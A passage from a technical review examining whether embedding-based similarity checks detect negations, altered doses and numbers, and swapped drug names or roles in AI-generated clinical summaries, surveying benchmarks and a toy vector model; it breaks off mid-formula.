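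Newer general-purpose models do better. Cao ran the benchmark on the eight models from the STS experiment, and they averaged 58.64%. Three embedding models built on large language models scored 55.03%, 58.52% and 81.78%. The best of the three still got nearly one item in five wrong and did worse than the best inference-tuned model from 2022. None of these experiments tested an embedding model released in 2026, so the newest ones may do better still.

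*ALIGN-SIM* (Mahajan, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) includes a related test that uses antonyms instead of "not". It checks whether a sentence lies closer to its paraphrase than to a version with one word replaced by its opposite, such as "more than a dozen" for "fewer than a dozen". This was one of five criteria, and none of the 13 models tested met all five, although most did well on SentEval, a standard set of tasks for sentence embeddings.

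### Is a high score for a negation really a mistake?

One objection to all these experiments is that a sentence and its negation really are similar, since they differ by one word and concern the same people, symptom and moment. Cao partly concedes this and attributes it to the scale that raters used for the STS Benchmark. On the rescaled version, 0 means different topics, 0.2 means the same topic without equivalence, and 0.4 means shared details. At 0.6 the texts are roughly equivalent but differ in some important information, at 0.8 they differ only in unimportant details, and at 1 they are completely equivalent. The scale measures mostly topic and has no level for contradiction. Cao finds that the models treat negated sentences much like pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, and considers this consistent with the scale.

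The objection also fits how people use embeddings in search. A doctor who searches a patient's record for chest pain probably wants the note that rules it out as well as the one that reports it. A model that placed the two notes far apart would be worse at finding both.

The objection explains the 99.27%, and perhaps the 51.57%, but not the 22.75%. A missing "not" is important information, so even a generous reading of the scale puts a negation at about 0.6, while the paraphrases in the 22.75% group have ratings of 0.8 or more. A model that scores the negation above the paraphrase is wrong by the benchmark's own definition. Cao didn't ask people to rate the negated sentences, so we don't know exactly what ratings they would have given, but probably few would have chosen 0.8.

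If the objection holds and a model is right to place "evidence of tumour" near "no evidence of tumour", then closeness is the wrong test of whether a summary is faithful. *QureRadEmbed* (2026), which presents an embedding for radiology reports, makes the similar point that the broad relevance training behind general embeddings doesn't specify how much a mismatch in side, severity or measurement should count.

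Some developers of radiology tools have responded by testing for contradictions separately. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025) describes a system that merges duplicate findings when their similarity in a clinical embedding reaches 0.9. Even that threshold could merge a new consolidation (an area of lung filled with fluid or other material) in the left lower lobe with one in the right, so the researchers added a blacklist of findings that the system must never merge, including findings that differ in diagnostic status. *RadSEM* (2026), a metric that compares radiology reports finding by finding, follows a rule called "compatibility before similarity". If one report asserts a finding and the other negates it, the metric treats the two as a contradiction and can't count them as a match, however similar their wording.

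## Do embeddings notice when a number, dose or unit changes?

Changing a number usually moves a sentence's embedding only a little, and how far it moves depends more on how the number is written than on how much it changes. The best evidence comes from finance questions and from short phrases such as "5 kilograms". There are few direct tests on medicine doses, so the claim that doses behave the same way is largely inferred from these results.

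### Questions that only the number can answer

*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) introduces EmbedNum-1K, a benchmark of 1,000 questions that finance professionals might ask a database. Each question comes with two answers that differ only in the number. For "Which stocks have a P/E ratio above 200?", one answer gives a stock's price-to-earnings ratio as 220 and the other as 180. A model scores a point if the right answer has the higher cosine similarity to the question, so guessing earns 50%. The researchers tested 13 models on each of 18 number formats.

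The models averaged 54%. The table gives the results for six of the formats.

| Number format | Example | Average accuracy | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One digit after "0." | 0.8 | 61.6% | 74.2% (NV-Embed-v2) |
| Percentage | 8% | 59.7% | 69.9% (Qwen3-Embedding-8B) |
| One digit | 8 | 55.9% | 62.5% (Qwen3-Embedding-8B) |
| One decimal place | 8.3 | 51.5% | 54.2% (text-embedding-3-small) |
| Three digits | 719 | 50.6% | 53.9% (Qwen3-Embedding-8B) |
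| Four digits | 3035 | 50.0% | 52.3% (Qwen3-Embedding-8B) |

With 1,000 questions, a model that guesses will often score as high as 52%, so the averages in the bottom three rows are no better than chance. All-MiniLM-L6-v2 never scored above 52.5% in any format. Models built on large language models did better than smaller, older models (56% against 51%), but most of that advantage came from short numbers. Fin-E5, which was tuned on financial text, did about as well as the general model it came from.

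Even the small margin over chance may exaggerate what the models can do. On the original whole-number questions, NV-Embed-v2 got 64% right when the question asked for a value above a threshold and 39% when it asked for one below. The right answer is the larger number in the first case and the smaller in the second, so the model picked the larger number more than 60% of the time in both cases. Eleven of the 13 models also favored the larger number.

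EmbedNum-1K tests something harder than a similarity check needs, though. Choosing between 220 and 180 requires identifying which one satisfies "above 200". A faithful summary usually repeats the source's number, so a check on a summary only has to detect a different one. A model could place 220 and 180 far apart and still fail the benchmark. The word-count embedding from the discharge-note example would score at chance on the benchmark, since neither answer shares a number with the question, yet it registers every changed number as a changed word.

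A smaller experiment in the same study is closer to what a similarity check does. Deng and colleagues put every whole number from 1 to 1,000 into the same sentence about the size of a shareholding, embedded each version with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, and compared it with the next. The similarities clustered near 1.0. When they embedded the numbers alone, the scores were lower and more spread out. High scores are reasonable for most of these steps, such as 500 to 501, because the change is tiny. But the step from 1 to 2 doubles the number, and the published results don't separate large relative changes from small ones. The experiment also used only one model, although it was among the best on the benchmark.

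The researchers suggest that the surrounding words use up most of the vector's capacity. When they shortened the questions to "Which number is above 200?", accuracy rose for several of the larger models, but to 57% at most. Clinical sentences usually have many surrounding words.

### Measurements with units

Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, embedded measurements of length, mass, volume and time without any surrounding sentence. They tested whether measurements that are close in reality are also close in the embedding space. For example, "2 metres" should be more similar to "2.5 metres" than to "7 metres". The tests covered 24 models and several ranges of values, the smallest from 0 to 10 and the largest reaching 100,000.

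Their main score is Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. It takes one measurement as a reference and checks, for every pair of the others, whether the model places the truly closer one nearer to the reference. Tau is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, multiplied here by 100. A perfect ranking scores 100, random order averages 0, and a reversed ranking scores −100.

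| Model | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct (best) | 50.3 | 75.4% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 43.2 | 71.8% |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 39.0 | 69.7% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 37.2 | 68.8% |
| embeddinggemma-300m (worst) | 25.4 | 62.9% |
| Average of all 24 | 35.8 | 68.1% |

The average model therefore gets about one comparison in three wrong, even though the test has no surrounding text. Average tau ranged only from 34.4 for mass, the hardest quantity, to 37.0 for time, the easiest. Larger models had no clear advantage, and the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Embedding scored slightly below the 0.6-billion version. Opitz and Michail included several models from 2026 and found no systematic improvement over older ones.

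The errors follow patterns that have little to do with quantity. Both of the models examined most closely, all-mpnet-base-v2 and Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, rated 2.5 kilograms as more similar to 7.5 kilograms than to 3 kilograms. The same happened with metres, litres and seconds. The models rated numbers with a decimal point as similar to each other, and did the same with whole numbers. The Qwen model also rated "nine liters" as dissimilar to every amount written in digits, including 9 litres, which could produce a false alarm when a summary turns "9" into "nine".

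Both models also handled unit conversion poorly. Equal lengths of time, such as an hour and 60 minutes, should have a similarity close to 1, whatever the amount. Neither model achieved this for any pair of units. The highest similarity was about 0.9, between seconds and milliseconds in the Qwen model. With all-mpnet-base-v2, similarity fell sharply as the amounts grew.

To find out what the models respond to instead, the researchers compared the embeddings of 100 random numbers between −1,000 and 1,000. For each pair, they measured the difference in value and the number of edits needed to turn one string into the other, counted in characters or in tokens, the pieces into which the model splits text. In 19 of the 24 models, similarity correlated more strongly with at least one of the two edit counts than with the difference in value. For Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, the tau was 47.6 for character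 edits and 11.7 for value. All-MiniLM-L6-v2 was one of the five exceptions, at 21.0 and 28.1, but its similarity also correlated more strongly with character edits when both numbers were whole.

The benchmark rewards a model for placing close amounts close together, so even a model with a perfect score would give 5 mg and 6 mg a high similarity. That would describe the quantities correctly, but a similarity check would still miss a wrong dose. Such a model should at least give a tenfold error a low similarity. The models in this study can't be relied on to do that, because the size of an error has too little influence on their similarity scores.

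### Is the information there but badly weighted?

Cosine similarity gives every position in the vector the same weight. If only a few positions held the numerical value, the others could obscure it, and a better formula might recover it from the same embeddings. Opitz and Michail tested this with a linear probe, a simple model that learns from examples how much weight to give the difference between two embeddings at each position. They trained it on some pairs of measurements and tested it on others, repeating this with five random splits.

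The probe raised the average tau by 3 points, from 33.4 to 36.4. The largest gain was 12.3 points, for e5-large-v2, which still reached only 48.1. No model got above 52, and all-MiniLM-L6-v2 didn't improve. So reweighting the vector is unlikely to fix a similarity check, at least for models like these. A more complex probe might extract more, but a developer would then be training a new detector rather than adjusting a formula.

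Deng and colleagues also trained a probe to recover the number from a sentence's embedding, and concluded that this was easier with the smaller, older models. Their figures can't support that conclusion. Adjusted R², which measures how well predictions fit, should never exceed 1, but every value they report lies between 1.01 and 4.98. Such values can arise when the vectors have more dimensions than the test has items.

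Older work suggests that the problem doesn't begin with the individual words. In *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019) probed embeddings of single words and numbers and found that two early methods, GloVe and word2vec, accurately encoded the size of numbers up to 1,000. BERT, which splits text into pieces as most current embedding models do, was less exact. Given five numbers between 0 and 9,999, a probe on its embeddings picked the largest 52% of the time, against 20% for guessing.

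### Tests on medical text

*MedFabric* (Kwok, Qian and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing doses. It is a benchmark of 646 pairs of answers to medical research questions. In each pair, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer and a copy with one small factual error. Changed numbers and doses make up 30.5% of the errors. In one pair, a cut-off for the density of plaque on a heart scan changes from 60 to 50.

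Three embedding models, including all-MiniLM-L6-v2, scored between 41% and 48% macro F1 when used alone to tell correct answers from false ones. Macro F1 averages performance on the two kinds of answer, and guessing would score about 50% on this evenly balanced set. Kwok and colleagues attribute the failure to the two answers in each pair having almost identical embeddings. The scores also cover swapped terms and reversed negations, because the researchers don't report the embedding models' results for numbers separately. The test is harder than ordinary summaries because they kept only errors that had fooled an LLM judge. The answers also come from published abstracts rather than clinical notes.

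Numbers were easier, however, for a detector built on a language model, which read each answer along with the evidence. It caught 76.5% of the changed numbers and doses but only 58.8% of the reversed negations. The researchers' explanation is that a dose either appears in the evidence or it doesn't. So a changed number may be among the easier errors to catch for a method that can read the digits.

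Scoring a whole note at once dilutes the error further. In *Objectify, Don't Delete*, Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues (2026) planted eleven kinds of defect in 40 reference clinical notes, including the removal of details such as doses, and compared each damaged note with the original. No defect changed the average score by more than 0.037 on any of the three reference metrics in their main comparison. One of these was BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of individual tokens, and another counted shared medical concepts, including dose and lab phrases. The researchers work for Suki AI, which makes an AI scribe, and were arguing for their own LLM judges, but the result fits the pattern that a single "not" changes the score less in a longer text.

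Older systems that rate the similarity of clinical sentences from 0 to 5 also had trouble with prescriptions. Ormerod, Martínez del Rincón and Devereux (2021), in *Predicting Semantic Similarity Between Clinical Sentence Pairs Using Transformer Models*, examined their system's 100 worst predictions. In 77 of them, it had rated the sentences too similar, and one recurring cause was pairs of prescriptions, such as ibuprofen 400 mg every four hours and gabapentin 300 mg at bedtime. *Using Character-Level and Entity-Level Representations* reports that another system gave 2.5 to a pair of prescriptions for completely different medicines, while experts had given the pair 1.0.

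Ormerod and colleagues' models read both sentences together, so doing that isn't enough by itself, at least for models of that generation. The experts' ratings may also be partly at fault. *The 2019 n2c2/OHNLP Track on Clinical Semantic Textual Similarity*, the organisers' account of the task, describes an annotator who rated oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, as closer to an antibiotic than to an antacid because oxycodone and the antibiotic appeared together more often in patients' records. A later system, described in *Graph-Augmented Cyclic Learning Framework for Similarity Estimation of Medical Clinical Notes* (2022), extracts the strength, dose and frequency from each sentence and subtracts one sentence's values from the other's, so it doesn't rely on the embedding for the numbers.

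### What this implies for 5 mg

The discharge note tells the patient to take apixaban 5 mg twice daily. The table lists five ways a summary could change that dose, with the number of character edits each one takes and the similarity from the word-count embedding for the nine-word sentence. A milligram is 1,000 micrograms (mcg).

| Dose in the summary | Error | Character edits | Word-count similarity |
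|---|---|---|---|
| 6 mg | 1.2 times the dose | 1 | 0.89 |
| 2.5 mg | half the dose | 2 | 0.89 |
| 50 mg | ten times the dose | 1 | 0.89 |
| 5 mcg | a thousandth of the dose | 1 | 0.89 |
| 5000 mcg | none | 4 | 0.78 |

Comparing word counts gives all four wrong doses the same score and the correct one a lower score. With a threshold of 0.8, the check would pass every error and flag the only faithful version. Counting character edits has much the same problem, since the tenfold overdose takes fewer edits than the halved dose.

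Trained embeddings won't reproduce these scores, and none of the results above measure trained embeddings on these sentences. But adjacent numbers in a full sentence scored near 1.0, similarity followed the written form more than the value in most models, and equal amounts in different units often scored well below 1. Together, these findings suggest that a wrong dose will usually pass at any of the thresholds described earlier, and that some faithful conversions will score lower than wrong doses. The evidence is weakest on whether 2.5 mg or 50 mg would score closer to 5 mg, because the two experiments conflict on what matters most. The decimal point sets 2.5 apart from 5, while 50 shares a digit with it, but the order could reverse depending on how a given model splits the numbers into pieces.

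It's also unclear how large a difference a check should tolerate. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) consulted clinicians and then drew up examples of serious and harmless changes to radiology reports in *ReEvalMed*. Changing a 3-cm mass to 8 cm is serious, but changing a breathing tube's position from "within 1 cm" of the point where the windpipe divides to "within 0.9 cm" is harmless. The serious change replaces one character and the harmless one takes three edits, so a score that follows the written form would rate the harmless change as worse.

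Numbers also cause problems in the step that finds the closest source chunk. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) tested search methods on number-heavy documents, where many lines are nearly identical except for their digits. On questions that asked for one printed figure from a named row and column, embedding search answered 12.5% correctly, against 70.8% for the researchers' own system. A week of blood results in a hospital record also contains nearly identical lines. A summary that gives Friday's potassium level wrongly could match Monday's line, or any other potassium line, closely enough to pass.

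## Do embeddings notice when names or roles are swapped?

Embeddings usually change more when a name is replaced than when two names trade places. An entity substitution replaces one name, drug or organisation with another, as when an AI scribe wrote nifedipine for ibuprofen. A role reversal keeps the same names but exchanges who does what to whom, as in the discharge note that stops apixaban and starts warfarin. Substitutions usually have a larger effect because they put at least one new word into the sentence, while reversals change only the word order.

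The word-count embedding shows the difference on the discharge note's second sentence. Rivaroxaban is another drug that prevents blood clots. Coumadin and Eliquis are brand names for warfarin and apixaban.

| Summary sentence | Faithful? | Word-count similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Stop warfarin and start rivaroxaban 5 mg twice daily. | no, wrong drug | 0.89 |
| Stop apixaban and start warfarin 5 mg twice daily. | no, roles reversed | 1 |
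| Stop Coumadin and start Eliquis 5 mg twice daily. | yes, brand names | 0.78 |

The only faithful sentence scores lowest because it has two new words. To handle names well, an embedding model has to give similar vectors to names that mean the same thing. General models often don't, as Spaanderman and colleagues found with "renal cell carcinoma" and RCC.

### Replacing one name with another

Hardly anyone seems to have measured how far an embedding moves when one drug name replaces another in a clinical sentence. The MedFabric results combine swapped medical terms with other errors, so they don't isolate the effect of a swap. The closest evidence comes from swapping the names of people, places and companies in other kinds of text.

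Manchanda and Shivaswamy (2025), in *What is in a name?*, replaced every person and country in short plot summaries of films and books with a random alternative. They made 20 versions of each plot and compared them with one another using 14 embedding models. The average similarity ranged from 0.68 to 0.89, depending on the model. It was below 0.8 for 13 of the models, so a check with a threshold of 0.8 would flag the typical pair. When they replaced only the people in the book plots, the averages rose to between 0.75 and 0.91.

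The models are therefore sensitive to names, which the researchers consider a flaw because they want to find texts with the same theme. They recommend removing names before embedding, but in a faithfulness check this would hide every name substitution.

Their opening example shows how strongly a name can affect similarity scores for short texts. In the first story, Alejandro examines an injured bird and feeds it. The second describes Jelani doing the same, in slightly different words. In the third, Alejandro tracks the injured bird and eats it. Thirteen of the 14 models rated the first story as more similar to the third than to the second. all-MiniLM-L6-v2 gave the first and third stories a score of 0.85, and the first and second a score of 0.66.

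These results probably overstate how well a check would catch a wrong name in a summary. Manchanda and Shivaswamy replaced every occurrence of every name, but a summary usually has only one wrong name. Every model's embeddings of a plot's versions were also more similar when all the replacement names came from a single country. If drug names behave the same way, swapping one blood thinner for another will be harder to detect than swapping a blood thinner for a skin cream.

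Embeddings did less well in a test with smaller changes. In *Domain-Specific Text Embedding Models for Entity Resolution*, Narayana, Srivardhani and Konda (2026) generated records of fictional companies and people. Each test case has an original record, a reworded version of it, and a similar record of a different company or person. The reworded version's similarity to the original was at least 0.10 higher than the other record's in 64% of the 2,000 cases with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, and in 61% with the larger bge-base-en-v1.5.

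The published examples from all-MiniLM-L6-v2 include some single-name changes:

- Changing a firm's city from Nimes to Paris gave a similarity of 0.989. Putting the correct address in a different order gave 0.987.
- Dropping one letter from an invented company name, Cenquay, gave 0.897. Abbreviating a word in the address gave 0.982.
- Shortening "Nuru Tadesse" to "Nuru T." and leaving out the country gave 0.750. A different Nuru Tadesse, living in another country, scored 0.772.

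The researchers chose these examples to show where the untrained models struggle. Many of the test cases change only the address, so the percentages don't measure sensitivity to names alone. The last example still matters for hospitals, where two patients can share a name.

Embedding models can also have trouble telling distinct technical terms from synonyms. *Monitoring Transformative Technological Convergence Through LLM-Extracted Semantic Entity Triple Graphs* (2025) tested four models, including all-MiniLM-L6-v2, on hand-picked pairs of synonyms, distinct terms and unrelated terms. None cleanly separated the synonyms from the distinct terms, so the researchers compared spellings instead.

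In medical notes, the wrong name often comes from the source. When the scribe listed a spouse's anxiety drug as the patient's, both the drug and the patient were in the conversation. Such an error is closer to a role reversal than to a substitution, because it adds no new word.

### The same words in a different order

Jina AI, which develops embedding models, has published examples of its own models failing on word order. Its jina-embeddings-v2 model gave a similarity of 0.98 between "She ate dinner before watching the movie" and a sentence that puts the film first. The newer jina-embeddings-v3 gave 0.99 between sentences about a flight from Berlin to Amsterdam and a flight in the opposite direction. Swapping the drinks in "Coffee tastes better than tea" gave a similarity of 0.95 with the v2 model and 0.97 with bge-base-en-v1.5.

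All of these pairs would pass every threshold described so far. But they are a handful of chosen sentences, and the company gives no scores for faithful rewordings of them, which might have scored even higher.

Jina AI also shuffled the words of 180 generated sentences at random, which turned most of them into nonsense. The v2 model still gave them an average similarity to the originals of 0.97 when the sentences were three tokens long and 0.93 when they were 30 tokens long. Longer sentences scored lower because shuffling moves more words over greater distances. A role reversal moves only two names in a sentence of any length, so length probably doesn't make it easier to detect. Jina AI also compared three versions of the BGE model, with 33 million to 335 million parameters, and found that the larger ones did only slightly better.

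Older models have this weakness too. Mahajan, Bansal and Karmaker (2023), in *The Daunting Dilemma with Sentence Encoders*, tested five models from 2014 to 2019 by swapping up to three pairs of words in a sentence. For all five, the jumbled sentence was usually closer to the original than a paraphrase was.

Another of their results is more relevant to summaries, because language models rarely write jumbled sentences. It uses PAWS, a set of sentence pairs that share nearly all their words but don't always mean the same thing. Sentence-BERT's average similarity was 0.97 for pairs with the same meaning, 0.96 for pairs with different meanings, and 0.01 for random pairs of unrelated sentences. The scores clearly separated sentences on different subjects, but they barely changed when nearly the same words had a different meaning.

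### Sentence Smith: paraphrases against altered sentences

Li, Michail and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence Smith*, tested whether 29 embedding models score a faithful paraphrase above an altered sentence. They produced the altered sentences in four steps:

1. A parser turns a sentence into a graph of its meaning, which records who does what to whom.
2. A rule changes one element of the graph.
3. A language model writes a new sentence from the altered graph.
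4. An entailment model compares the new sentence with the original. The researchers keep it only if the model is more than 90% confident that the two contradict each other.

A role swap turns "The snake bites the tiger" into "The tiger bites the snake". A faithful paraphrase, "A tiger is being bitten by a serpent", looks much less like the original.

The researchers started with 1,737 paraphrase pairs from PAWS and 11,456 written by ChatGPT. Two people checked 200 of the altered sentences and found the meaning had changed in at least 98% of them, although more than a third were less fluent than the originals. A model failed if it scored the altered sentence at least as high as the paraphrase.

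| Change | What the rule does | How often it fooled the models |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym | replaces a word with its opposite | 30.96% |
| Negation | negates part of the sentence | 29.17% |
| Role swap | exchanges two elements of the graph | 20.84% |
| Deletion | removes a detail | 10.33% |
| Hypernym | replaces a word with a broader one, such as "snake" with "animal" | 8.69% |

The models missed role swaps less often than negations, which seems surprising given Jina AI's scores. One reason may be that the rule swaps two random elements, which are not always the doer and the receiver of an action. The rewriting can also introduce other changes. It turned a sentence about Jean-Marc Wenger, who lives in Klingau, into "Jean-Marc Klonau a Wenger resident found gold". Misspelled names and broken grammar make the change easier to detect, so the models would probably miss a clean swap of two drug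 names more often.

The results also depend heavily on the paraphrases. Li and colleagues' accuracy figures for each model imply that, on average, the altered sentence scored higher than the paraphrase in about 8% of the PAWS cases and 42% of the ChatGPT cases. PAWS paraphrases share most of their words with the originals, with an average overlap (shared words divided by all distinct words in the two sentences) of 0.90. The models therefore give them very high scores, which an altered sentence can't easily exceed. ChatGPT's paraphrases have an overlap of only 0.40, so their scores are lower.

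LLM summaries usually rephrase their source, so the ChatGPT set better shows how a similarity check would perform. The percentages in the table seem to be unweighted averages of the two sets, since together they come to about 25%, halfway between 8% and 42%. If so, the rate for role swaps among the ChatGPT paraphrases is probably well above 21%.

The best model, sentence-t5-large, failed on 18% of the ChatGPT cases, and all-MiniLM-L12-v2, a larger version of the model that many checks use, failed on 44%. Sentence-T5 was also the exception in the negation tests by Petcu and colleagues.

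Developers would have trouble finding the better models in the usual rankings. MTEB, a large benchmark that covers search, classification and other tasks, ranks the 29 models quite differently from Sentence Smith, with a rank correlation of only 0.54. The model cde-small-v1 came first on MTEB but 19th on Sentence Smith, while sentence-t5-large came 16th on MTEB and first on Sentence Smith.

An entailment model filtered the test sentences, so another entailment model would look nearly perfect on them, and the test can't fairly compare embeddings with entailment checks. The filter also removes alterations that an entailment model finds hard to classify. In the worked example, it rejected the role swap and kept only the negation and the antonym. When the researchers repeated the test with sentences that the entailment model had rated as probably neutral, the ranking of the embedding models stayed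 much the same (0.91). This suggests that the ranking doesn't depend much on the filter, but the percentages might.

### How much of the problem is shared wording?

The gap between PAWS and the ChatGPT paraphrases suggests that models respond largely to shared words. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested this directly with short instructions about software and clinical work. Each instruction had same-meaning and opposite-meaning versions, and both kinds came in close and distant wording. The reversals change decisions rather than swap names. In a related test, one pair changes "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and scores 0.96.

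Frias measured AUROC, which here is the probability that a faithful version scores higher than a reversed one. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Frias first compared reversals in close wording with faithful versions in distant wording, which is how people naturally write them. In 13 of 18 comparisons the AUROC was exactly 0, so every reversal scored higher than every faithful version.

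Results were much better when the faithful and reversed versions had similar amounts of shared wording. The two strongest models scored between 0.79 and 0.90, although the model in the deployed system that Frias audited stayed near chance. So some embeddings register the reversal, but a large difference in wording can hide it.

A similarity check can't control how closely the wording of two sentences matches. Frias found that the best threshold shifted by between 0.11 and 0.56 depending on whether the wording was close or distant, so no single threshold suits both copied and rephrased sentences. The test was small, with ten pairs for each combination of meaning and wording, and only one annotator labelled them.

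### Do people think the reversed sentences are similar?

As with negation, one could object that a sentence and its reversal really are similar. Human ratings from *Compositionality and Sentence Meaning* (Fodor, De Deyne and Suzuki, 2024) help to settle this. About 20 people rated each of the 2,800 sentence pairs in the STS3k dataset. Some pairs swap two elements, as in "The professor asked the student for help" and "The student asked the professor for help", and others swap three or four.

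People rated the sentences as less similar with each additional swap, but the scores from most embedding models changed much less. The ratings may understate how different the meanings are, because people were told to consider the individual words as well as the overall idea.

The researchers then calculated how strongly each model's scores correlated with the human ratings. They reported the correlations for ordinary pairs separately from those for adversarial pairs, in which shared words are a poor guide to meaning.

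| Method | Ordinary pairs | Adversarial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the word vectors | 0.80 | −0.29 |
| OpenAI embeddings | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| DefSent, the best sentence embedding on adversarial pairs | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| VerbNet-CN, which compares role by role | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Only about half of the adversarial pairs swap roles. Most of the others add details to a sentence, such as the time or place of a plane crash, so role swaps alone don't explain the low correlations. The dataset also leaves out proper names, so it can't show what happens when two patients' names are swapped.

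Unlike the rest, VerbNet-CN first identifies the role of each part of a sentence, such as who acts and what they act on, and then compares the parts that have the same role. In the discharge note, it would compare the drug to stop in the source with the drug to stop in the summary, so swapping the two drugs would lower the score. But the researchers corrected some of its sentence analyses by hand. A similar method without those corrections scored 0.61 on the adversarial pairs.

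## Why do embeddings blur these differences, and can retraining fix it?

A sentence vector combines contributions from every word, so changing one word usually moves it only a little. Standard training does little to increase that movement. Retraining can make a model far more sensitive to one kind of error, such as a missing "not", but it doesn't reliably help with other kinds and often makes the model worse at search.

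### A toy model of a sentence vector

Suppose each word has a vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to every other word's vector, and a sentence's vector is the sum of its words' vectors. If no word repeats within a sentence, the similarity score for two sentences is the number of words they share divided by the square root of the product of their word counts, as with the word-count embedding in the discharge-note examples.

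Replacing one word in a sentence of *n* words leaves *n* − 1 shared words, so the cosine is (*n* − 1)/*n*. Inserting "not" keeps all *n* words but makes one sentence a word longer, so the cosine is √(*n*/(*n* + 1)). Swapping two words doesn't change the sum, so the cosine is exactly 1.

| Change | Cosine | 12 words | 30 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange two words | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Insert "not" | √(*n*/(*n* + 1)) | 0.96 | 0.98 |
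| Replace one word, such as a drug name | (*n* − 1)/*n* | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Faithful paraphrase that replaces a third of the words | 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

A reversed negation moves the vector only about half as far as a wrong drug name does, because it adds a word without removing one. In a longer sentence, the errors are harder to detect, while the paraphrase scores no better.

Trained models improve on this by giving synonyms similar vectors. Suppose each of the four new words in the 12-word paraphrase has a similarity of *s* to the word it replaces. The paraphrase then scores (8 + 4*s*)/12, which is higher than the score of the sentence with "not" once *s* is above 0.88. But trained models also give related drugs similar vectors. If warfarin and apixaban have a similarity of 0.8, the score of the sentence with the wrong drug rises from 0.92 to 0.98, and the paraphrase scores higher only if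 *s* is above 0.95.

### What real models do differently

Current embedding models are transformers, which compute a vector for each token from the whole sentence. The word "not" can therefore change the vectors of the words around it, which can't happen in the toy model. The transformer then pools the token vectors into one, usually by averaging them or by taking the vector of a special token.

The token vectors are also far from perpendicular. *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (Nastase and Merlo, 2025) compared several ways of representing the same sentence with four models from the BERT family. In all four, the average of a sentence's token vectors was very close to the vector of a single token picked at random. Each token vector carries much of the context, so two sentences that share most of their words will have similar token vectors.

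Real models also represent who does what to whom. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, approximated each sentence embedding as a sum over its words, combining each word's vector with a vector for its role, such as subject or object. The sum explained more than 90% of the variation in embeddings from three models, including Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Simple classifiers could also identify the subject, verb and object from the embeddings with high accuracy. All the test sentences followed the template of "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs, so clinical sentences might be harder.

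This can be consistent with the 0.99 that Jina AI reported for two flights in opposite directions, because an embedding can record a role reversal while cosine similarity hardly changes. If we add role vectors to the toy model and swap two words in a 12-word sentence, the cosine falls to 10/12, or 0.83, when the two role vectors are perpendicular. When the role vectors have a similarity of 0.9, it falls only to (10 + 2 × 0.9)/12, or 0.98. Zhang and McCoy's mathematics implies that a classifier can recover the roles in either case, provided that the role vectors are linearly independent (no role's vector is a combination of the others).

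### Why longer chunks make it worse

A source chunk can hold several sentences. In the toy model, if a chunk has five 12-word sentences with no repeated words, a summary sentence that copies one of them exactly scores 12/√(12 × 60), or 0.45. One wrong word lowers the score to 0.41, a drop of 0.04 instead of the 0.08 for a single-sentence source. The threshold also has to be below 0.45 to pass even an exact copy.

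Real models show the same link between shared words and similarity. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) compared sentences before and after replacing a phrase, sometimes with random words that made the sentence nonsensical. The two versions were more similar for natural English sentences, which averaged 23.4 words, than for simple five-word ones. In the toy model, replacing two words in sentences of those lengths would give scores of 0.91 and 0.60. Contextual models depended less on sentence length than older ones did, but shared wording still dominated the similarity scores in every type of model.

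Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, argue that mixed content matters more than length itself. They treat a chunk's vector as the average of its sentence vectors and prove a formula for how far, on average, the sentences lie from it. For *k* sentences with an average cosine distance of *C* from one another, the average distance from the chunk is

1 − √(1 − *C*(*k* − 1)/*k*)

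Ten closely related sentences with *C* = 0.2 have an average similarity of 0.91 to their chunk. With *C* = 0.6, roughly what the researchers measured with the bge-large model across whole collections of text, the average is 0.68. An exact copy of a source sentence would then typically score below 0.7, the default threshold in two Guardrails AI validators. A clinical note paragraph that covers chest pain, a potassium result and a follow-up appointment is an example of such mixed text.

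The researchers also embedded groups of ten sentences from scientific papers as single texts, because real models don't simply average sentence vectors. The groups contained consecutive, scattered or randomly chosen sentences. The more varied a group was, the further its vector lay from the vectors of its sentences, with a rank correlation of 0.88.

By contrast, comparing two long texts raises the similarity score. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) describes an experiment that cut the same 20,000 comments to various lengths and measured how similar they were to one another overall. With the sentence-embedding model BGE, the measure rose from 0.45 at ten words to 0.61 at 150 words. Longer excerpts usually cover more topics, so the experiment can't separate the effect of length from that of mixed content. Either way, a fixed threshold becomes more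 lenient when a check compares whole documents and stricter when it compares one sentence with a long chunk.

Typical scores also vary between models. In the same study, random pairs of comments had an average similarity of 0.11 with mpnet and 0.52 with BGE. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore reject most unrelated pairs with mpnet and pass many of them with BGE.

### How training produces the problem

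Embedding models usually start from a language model that has learned to predict words from their context. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) trace the weakness with negation to this method, which relies on the distributional hypothesis, the idea that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts. But words with opposite meanings do too. "Increase" and "decrease" fit into almost the same sentences, as do the drug names "warfarin" and "apixaban", so a model that learns from context gives the words in each pair similar vectors.

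Developers then usually train the model further with contrastive learning, which moves the vectors of matching texts together and those of other texts apart. Gao, Yao and Chen (2021), in *SimCSE*, used a common version of the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. For a sentence with vector *h* and a matching text with vector *h*⁺, the loss is

−log [ exp(cos(*h*, *h*⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(cos(*h*, *hⱼ*⁺)/τ) ]

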